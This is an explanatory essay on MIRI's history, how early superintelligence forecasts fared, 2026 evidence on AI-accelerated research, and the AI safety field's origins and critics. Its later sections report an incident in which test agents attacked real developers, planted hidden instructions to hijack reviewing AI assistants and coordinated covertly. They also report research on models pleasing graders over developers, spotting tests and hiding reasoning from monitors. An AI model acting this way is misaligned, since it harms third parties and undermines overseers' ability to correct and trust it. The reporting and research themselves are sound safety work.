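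He therefore thought that tools and agents needed the same experts, people who could look at the mathematics of an AI and see what it would do in the world. He also denied that the institute had been careless in not discussing tools. Good, Vinge and many leading AI researchers had thought about the problem without proposing Karnofsky's solution, and most had a favourite of their own. As for the 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 brilliant and careful people would miss something.

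Yudkowsky showed that giving advice isn't automatically safe, but not that it is as dangerous as acting. A person who reads a plan before carrying it out has at least one chance to stop. Karnofsky's own definition raises a larger difficulty, because anyone who owns a powerful tool can make it an agent by telling it to carry out the plan instead of explaining it. Muehlhauser noted that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had expected this reply. He thought a team hungry enough for power to do that would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be needed to stop it. This leaves Hibbard's question of who would control the machines, which better tools or theories can't settle.

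Karnofsky was right that the institute had assumed an advanced AI would be an agent and had hardly defended the assumption. He was not persuaded by the replies about the organisation either. If its mission was to provide experts on every aspect of AI risk, he wrote, donors would find its results harder to judge and should demand stronger evidence of its ability. But he said his views were open to revision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he later helped found, had given the institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

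### The reforms and the new name

Muehlhauser had begun to reform the institute before Karnofsky's post appeared. The institute published a strategic plan and regular progress reports, and in 2012 it moved its courses on better reasoning into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. That November, Yudkowsky and three other mathematically minded researchers, including Paul Christiano, spent a week on one problem in Friendly AI. They estimated that their result was worth one to three papers.

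In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the institute had spent most of its 12 years building a movement. That is a fair description of its work since 2006, although it was founded to write a seed AI. The same newsletter announced that Hibbard, who had called the institute's guidelines a fundamental error nine years earlier, had won its $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and was joining as a research associate.

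The institute also sold the Summit that month to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies. Singularity University (2012) said in its press release that it was also acquiring the institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. Most of the money from the Summit went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

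The sale meant the institute needed another name, because the two organisations were easy to confuse. Muehlhauser added that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan"-sounding name, and had warned that its work might change. University departments tended to choose very general names for the same reasons. The new name was also easy to spell and suited the turn towards technical research. In the discussion of *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong reader passed on a friend's view that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler, but agreed that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

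The institute kept its original ambition when it changed its name. Its mission statement for 2013 put research, publicity and advice first, but also allowed it, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

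## How have their predictions fared?

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky each predicted when machines more intelligent than people would arrive, and most of the dates they gave have passed. By December 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence. The early writers also predicted how people would build such a machine, how fast it would improve and how it would behave, and some of these predictions have proved much more accurate than the dates.

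### The dates

| Who | Made in | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design machines, and explosive progress in science, in 1978 | Wrong by at least 48 years |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, more probably than not | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, with surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Late for 2023, but the window is still open |
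| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Computing speed grows without limit in 2021 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, or preferably 2005, as a target | Missed |

Vinge did best, though a range 25 years wide is easier to hit than a single year. His forecast is also hard to score, because the abilities of AI systems in 2026 are so uneven. In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Yet in October OpenAI's agents could finish only 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In 2002 Yudkowsky already expected such unevenness.

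Yudkowsky set his target of 2010 because he expected an early war fought with nanotechnology. That forecast also failed, since nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines Drexler described.

### A machine nobody wrote

The institute expected a small team to write a mind as a program, module by module, which would then read and rewrite its own code. Leading AI systems were developed differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that developers mostly harness intelligence from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a neural network to predict a very large body of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the network practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

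Good came much closer with his idea of a neural network that would learn from reward and correction. In 1962 he also predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if machines learned to translate almost perfectly, since both tasks depend on meaning. He was right to connect the two, as the same language models now do both.

The sign Vinge suggested in 1998 also appeared, as programmers turned to less predictable methods closer to biology and software did not hold hardware back. His guess that amplified humans would probably come before superhuman AI has fared less well. He also thought the internet might "wake up" first, but its main contribution has been the text on which companies train their models.

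Training on this scale is expensive, so Hibbard was right to expect wealthy organisations, rather than a handful of programmers, to own the most powerful machines. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan included one very good forecast, that the first products would be tools for programmers. Coding is now among the most important uses of AI, although the tools' skill comes from training rather than from the special "codic cortex" he wanted to design.

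The institute was also right that people would build agents as well as the advice-giving tools that Karnofsky preferred. Companies now sell systems that write and run programs and use the internet, because customers want the work done for them.

### Which safety arguments needed the wrong machine?

*Creating Friendly AI* depends heavily on a program that people can read. Its programmers would give the AI a supergoal, explain their reasons, and rely on the AI to find mistakes in the goals they had written. Nobody writes the goals of a neural network. They emerge from training, if "goals" is the right word for what emerges. Anthropic researchers who study the insides of language models wrote in 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Legg's 2008 objection that safety work without a concrete design would miss important things looks strong in hindsight.

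The fear of an obscure project also depended partly on the idea that intelligence needed only a brilliant design. If that were true, a few people with rented computers might overtake everyone else before anyone noticed. But training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is difficult to hide. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI might have less in common with a person than a petunia does is harder to apply to a machine trained on billions of pages of human writing. It may still be true of whatever drives the machine's behaviour.

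Other arguments apply to any machine that learns to pursue something. Yudkowsky told a story about a network that was meant to recognise tanks but learned to recognise cloudy weather. That may never have happened, but there are now real cases like it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an AI that was trained to collect a coin, but learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the game level. Another system, meant to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

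This kind of error is more worrying in neural networks. The programmer of a hand-written AI could at least look for the line containing "cloudy", but the builders of a network have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. The early writers had argued that this behaviour might mislead them.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In October 2026, Infobae reported on a securities filing in which Anthropic said Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The research and development estimate is more relevant to an intelligence explosion but less certain, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

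The amount of code is a poor guide to progress. Anthropic had earlier said that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, inferred from this only that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. METR had found in March that human maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular coding benchmark.

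METR then looked at the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests of ability. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

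METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. This number is crucial to Good's argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, tried to work out how much help researchers must be getting. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each had contributed half of the old rate of growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, the methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double (0.5 + 0.5 ×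 3 = 2). She allows for a range of two to three.

Better methods also come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power is fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

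Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day outside. Yudkowsky used the same idea in a 1996 calculation, in which thinking ten times faster brought ten times the progress. Cotra estimates that it would bring about twice the progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Her figure comes from a simple model, not a measurement, but it shows how much difference leaving out factories and test runs could make to a prediction.

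Anthropic's faster pace may also have a less exciting explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show one similar jump about a year later, so the company may simply have reached the same improvement in reinforcement learning after OpenAI did.

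### The fall in pretraining loss

A second kind of evidence comes from the *pretraining loss* figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI gives the loss as log-perplexity. If it used natural logarithms, a model gives a typical correct next piece of text a probability of 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 and 47 per cent at 0.76.

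In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

The timing also fits an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research all at once. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it will flatten out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI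 took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on.

Even an accurate loss curve would measure only part of what an AI can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Conversely, METR found no break in two broader capability indexes to match the break in OpenAI's loss, and tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

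Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He had not predicted this either, and the lack of such predictions is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop just before a dangerous ability arrives, because the ability can appear without warning while the loss falls smoothly.

Google DeepMind's experience points the other way. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International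 reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

These statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a lot to each new model while overall progress stays on trend, if the work is also getting harder. This is what Chalmers's critics would expect. A change within a few weeks is also possible. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than an internal index.

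Independent tests have also given mixed results. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete used to double every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of ability and finds no acceleration in one of them, a test in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

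### How far this is from a hard takeoff

If getting from human level to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace, it would take five at double the pace. To do it in two weeks, AI research would have to go 260 times as fast. Most of the 2026 measurements show an increase of about two times. The largest increase is seven times, for the fall in loss, but nobody can convert loss into a measure of intelligence.

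A single round of improvement also still takes too long for a takeoff within weeks. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. This matters because, as Ord's work on generation time explains, the next model can't help to build its successor until it exists, however clever it is. A takeoff within weeks would need much shorter training runs, or big improvements that don't require a new run.

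Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research even if computing power doesn't grow, and the research has to produce more capable AI even as ideas get harder to find. He thinks the METR assessment strengthens the case for the first link most. It is also evidence against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent almost any gain from extra labour, though the shortage could still limit progress later. He concludes that progress may or may not accelerate once AI does all the research. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to the next, reaches superintelligence within a year.

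Better evidence for a hard takeoff would be AI progress that kept accelerating while computing power stayed fixed. A single jump would not be enough. The time between generations of AI would shrink from months to weeks and then to days, and research would not slow down when people stopped contributing. If Yudkowsky was right that a single project would pull ahead of the others, its lead would also grow with each generation.

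So far the lead has changed hands. OpenAI moved ahead in 2024 by improving faster, and Anthropic later caught up. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that some freely available models matched the hacking skills of leading private models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Hanson predicted in 2008 that ideas would leak and competitors would copy them, and so far he has been right on this point.

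The record so far does not rule out a later hard takeoff. Yudkowsky expected it to begin when an AI could keep improving without its programmers, and no company has reported reaching that stage. But AI has already become increasingly capable over several years before any such moment, and the institute's 2001 design assumptions did not include such a period.

### An attack in the open

In 2001, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that an AI could probably hide hostile thoughts, but the AIs in the most alarming incident of 2026 barely hid theirs.

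From 25 to 28 July AISI tested how well AI agents could solve two hacking challenges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what they were capable of. AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, records 19 cases across 122 attempts in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Some targets were real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

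In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but apparently decided that the developers were part of the test. It also hid instructions in its code to hijack any AI assistant that reviewed the code. In another run, an agent put its own password in a public place so that other agents taking the test could find it and coordinate.

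Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the challenges wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. Even so, the agents went to extremes to solve a hard problem, which is how Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected an AI to go wrong, as in their example of the solar system turned into a calculator.

AISI published a follow-up study, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", on 23 October. The researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, though it often said that attacking would be harmful when they asked it separately. The result supports the old argument that a machine can understand what people consider wrong and still do it. In 1996, Yudkowsky had assumed that such understanding would be enough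 to make a machine behave well.

The agents' reasoning was readable, but AISI discovered the incident only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its computers on the fourth day. Readable reasoning protects people only if somebody checks it in time. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they had become safer or had only recognised the test.

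### Pleasing the grader

Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate good behaviour while people could still switch it off. In July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured a simpler version of this problem. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

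They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain style of code and that another party, such as the developers, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Since both copies had read about the same styles and the same people, a difference in the code they wrote would show whose wishes they followed.

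The researchers called this difference the *grader gap*:

Grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader likes it and the developers don't) − (rate when the developers like it and the grader doesn't)

For example, if the first copy used the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

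Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow as o3's training went on, while the model's preferences between users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less. They also gave the models a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty than the early version's did. The researchers checked their method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

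The experiment shows that a model doesn't need a plan to cause the problem Yudkowsky worried about, because a model that only wants a good grade can behave exactly like one that cares about honesty while somebody is grading them. It does not show that o3 had a secret plan. The researchers taught o3 the beliefs they wanted to test, and their definition covers a model that wants approval for its own sake as well as one that is waiting for a better opportunity.

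AI models are also getting better at recognising tests designed to catch bad behaviour. METR's researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. They reported in November that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

### Reading the machine's mind

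If good behaviour isn't enough, researchers can try to look at the reasoning behind it. Most leading models write out some of their reasoning in words, which gives people an advantage Yudkowsky did not count on. That advantage may be shrinking. According to Huxiu, OpenAI found in November that models with lower pretraining loss were better at complex reasoning without writing out the steps, and it had already found its model GPT-6 Astra somewhat harder to monitor. In April METR's researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. On new tasks, the models' average success rate at this rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent, which is still low.

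Researchers can instead examine the network directly. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

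## How much of today's AI safety field comes from this circle?

Some of the people who now test AI models once worked with the institute. METR, which assessed Anthropic's progress, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Christiano worked briefly on Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2012, later worked at OpenAI, and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

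The institute's share depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that covers any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. That would include engineers who keep self-driving cars from hitting people and researchers who study bias in face recognition, and hardly any of their work depended on the institute. The institute's share is much larger in the narrower field of preventing catastrophes from very capable AI.

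### The people at the AI companies

Legg knew the circle well before co-founding DeepMind. He worked for Goertzel's AI company around 2000, and in 2008 the institute's Canadian counterpart gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research. He and Hassabis met Thiel around the time they spoke at the 2010 Summit, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. Hassabis has said he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. This is good evidence that the circle helped DeepMind find money, but weaker evidence that it shaped DeepMind's ideas. Legg had written his thesis under Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical theory of intelligence drew little on the institute's work.

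The plainest statement about OpenAI comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there for that decision, so he should know, but he was also teasing Yudkowsky and may have exaggerated.

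The evidence about Anthropic is second-hand. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, quotes a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. According to the profile, Amodei enthused to a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and said the singularity could happen within their lifetimes. Torres, a fierce critic of the whole circle, says the profile also presents Yudkowsky's work as a major influence on Amodei. According to the translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), an employee told The Information that the singularity is always on Amodei's mind, and Amodei has had Anthropic's economists model what it would do to American output and unemployment. Amodei clearly took the idea seriously from early on, but he could have got it from Kurzweil without the institute's influence.

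Jan Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he thanked MIRI for enabling him to run research workshops. He listed MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute among six bodies that had supported his travel, and thanked four friends for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong. But he thanked Hutter "first and foremost", for the theory without which the thesis would not have existed. An Australian university paid for his studies.

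The institute also contributed some of the mathematics. In one of his chapters, Leike asks how several agents can learn to predict each other when each one's behaviour depends on what it expects the others to do. His solution uses "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the devices. Researchers at the institute had helped invent these oracles. Even so, Leike wrote in his introduction that serious researchers had avoided human-level AI for decades and had left the subject mostly to "crackpots", whom he did not name.

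### Donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and arranged to meet him. He later gave money to the institute, invested early in DeepMind, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) records that he also helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. This link is more direct than most in this history because Tallinn himself has said what changed his mind.

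Musk came to AI safety through Bostrom. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that October he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a newly founded non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

The field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), came to AI safety partly through disagreement with the institute. It grew out of the work of Karnofsky and others at GiveWell, and it belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the available money and time. Karnofsky rejected the institute in 2012 but accepted that its subject mattered, and Open Philanthropy gave far more money to other work on the subject than to the institute. Transformer reports that the donor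 has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, about 380 times the institute's entire budget for 2009.

### From Oxford to the laboratory

Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in November 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute gave Ord, Sandberg and others university posts to study questions that most departments ignored. *Superintelligence* (2014) came out of this work. The book cites Yudkowsky often, but Bostrom wrote it for academics, and it reached many people who would never have read a mailing list.

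The concern about deceptive AI is strong evidence of this circle's influence, because the same argument recurs over the years and some of the same people passed it on. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to assume that an AI could hide hostile thoughts. Bostrom's book describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how ordinary training might produce such a system, and called the result "deceptive alignment". Hubinger worked at the institute before he moved to Anthropic, where he now leads alignment science. Researchers there and elsewhere have since looked for this behaviour in real models.

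Citations are weaker evidence, because they show only that an author knew a work. The standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentions Yudkowsky's Friendly AI in its 2009 edition. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites Good and Vinge in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* to reject their predictions.

Pueyo, an ecologist who had no part in the circle, goes further. He thinks the whole discussion follows Yudkowsky's 2001 book in asking whether the first superintelligence will be friendly or hostile. This makes the danger look like a technical problem, he argues, when it is also a political one. He imagines a world in which programmers have solved the technical part and companies compete with almost no restrictions. The earnings that companies keep are:

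Retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − wear and tear − taxes

Companies that keep more of what they earn can grow faster, so in the long run competition favours those that pay the least to workers, owners and governments. If machines can do all the work, including the managing, the companies could go on growing without benefiting anybody. Pueyo makes the strong assumption that governments would hardly interfere. But in his example, disaster happens even though every AI does what its makers intended, and Hibbard had complained in 2003 that the institute neglected such cases.

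### Turing, Wiener and the engineers

The field also draws on writers who came before the institute. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). He also wrote that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell, who founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016, often quotes that sentence.

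Good mentioned extermination in 1959, more than twenty years before the 1983 Vinge essay that Klainerman treats as the true origin of the extinction warning. The older warnings are hard to separate from the institute's history, however, because Good had worked with Turing, Vinge had read Good, and Yudkowsky had read Vinge.

Work on reliable machine learning is more independent of this circle. In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere found that they could make a neural network misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Hundreds of papers on such errors followed. This research didn't depend on a theory of superintelligence, because the errors matter for practical tasks such as recognising stop signs in a self-driving car.

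The two traditions met in 2017, when Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues published a way to train an AI on people's preferences. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the AI learns to behave in ways that this network scores highly. Companies later used a version of this to make language models helpful and polite. Four of the six authors had some connection with the circle, but the method came from reinforcement learning, and academics had already trained simple programs on human feedback. The method is also closer to Hibbard's 2003 proposal than to anything in *Creating Friendly AI*, and has the same weakness as that proposal, which is that the AI learns to please a judge.

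### What if the institute had never existed?

Without this circle, most of the arguments would still have been available, because Good, Wiener and Vinge had published them. Companies would also have needed to make language models follow instructions, since few customers would pay for models that didn't. Somebody would probably have developed preference training within a few years of 2017.

The early researchers and donors would have been harder to replace. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". A young academic who needs grants has little reason to take up such a subject. In 2008 and 2009 the main American association for AI held a panel on the long-term future. According to Pueyo, the panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though some recommended more research. The association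 did not go on to build a field. Without Yudkowsky's essays and the donors who read them, research on deception and loss of control would probably have begun several years later and with far fewer people.

Without the institute, the models might also have arrived later. If Altman is right about how DeepMind and OpenAI started, the institute helped create the companies whose race it now wants to stop. Faster chips and better neural networks would have attracted investors eventually, so the institute probably brought the race forward by a few years at most. Nobody knows whether the early start on safety made up for the earlier race.

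### A transhumanist inheritance

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published the best-known hostile account of the field's origins. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI, and Torres is a philosopher who once worked for Kurzweil and believed in much of what the pair now attack. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (closely related to Extropianism), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

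Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build general AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among the builders, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility. They want researchers to make systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of trying to build a machine that does everything.

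The later part of this lineage is sound, since the institute grew out of the Extropian and Singularitarian mailing lists. The link to eugenics is more disputable. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. But most Extropians were libertarians who wanted people to choose enhancements for themselves, while many eugenicists had wanted the state to decide who could have children. Gebru and Torres can reply that private choices may still rest on a ranking of human lives. They can also point to Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians list, which contained racist claims about intelligence. He apologised for it in 2023.

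Other scholars have built on their account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity AI safety researchers hope to save does not really include Black and marginalised people, and that researchers design their safety frameworks without consulting the communities affected. The second claim is stronger, because anyone can check it and it would matter even if the history of eugenics had nothing to do with AI.

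The writer Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that human minds are nothing special, and an outsider may notice this more easily than they do. Brennan objects when Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a major disagreement that the label can hide. MIRI blames the culture of speed and competition for the danger, while Andreessen defends that culture and considers talk of existential risk harmful.

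Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. If AI may drive humanity extinct within thirty years, even people who care only about those alive today have every reason to worry about it. Otherwise, longtermists should worry more about something else, such as climate change. James Hughes, who directs the institute that republished Goertzel's "Scary Idea", and the researcher Eli Sennesh have attacked the label from the left in an essay whose title compares it to a conspiracy theory. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) links to the essay.

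An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares the singularity to religion, drawing on the scholar Robert Geraci, who found in Moravec and Kurzweil the old story of an upheaval followed by paradise. The likeness is real, and it may explain why some people find the singularity so attractive. But it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since nuclear war would also be an apocalypse and is a real danger.

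These histories can't show whether the warnings are true. Even if everyone who fears deceptive AI had learned the fear from an Extropian, an AI could still deceive its makers, and researchers would have to study AIs to find out whether it does. Origins matter more when people ask the public to take a forecast on trust. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above one in ten. In the personal essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) responded that the loudest warnings come from a single internet subculture about 25 years old.

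Duncan's point is a good reason to discount agreement among forecasters who learned from the same books. If the errors of twenty equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Nobody knows the true correlation, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement in the field than outsiders may expect, which suggests that the correlation is well below 1.

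### A community of belief

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. It examines the field's online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A typical recruit might be a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. By then, the student's friends, career plan and idea of good evidence would all have come from the same community.

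This account explains how a small group gained its influence, but it would fit many successful sciences. Physicists also train their students, share jargon and trust people they know. AI safety differs in how much of its work outsiders get to check, and Transformer's report suggests that they have checked too little. Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion happens, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

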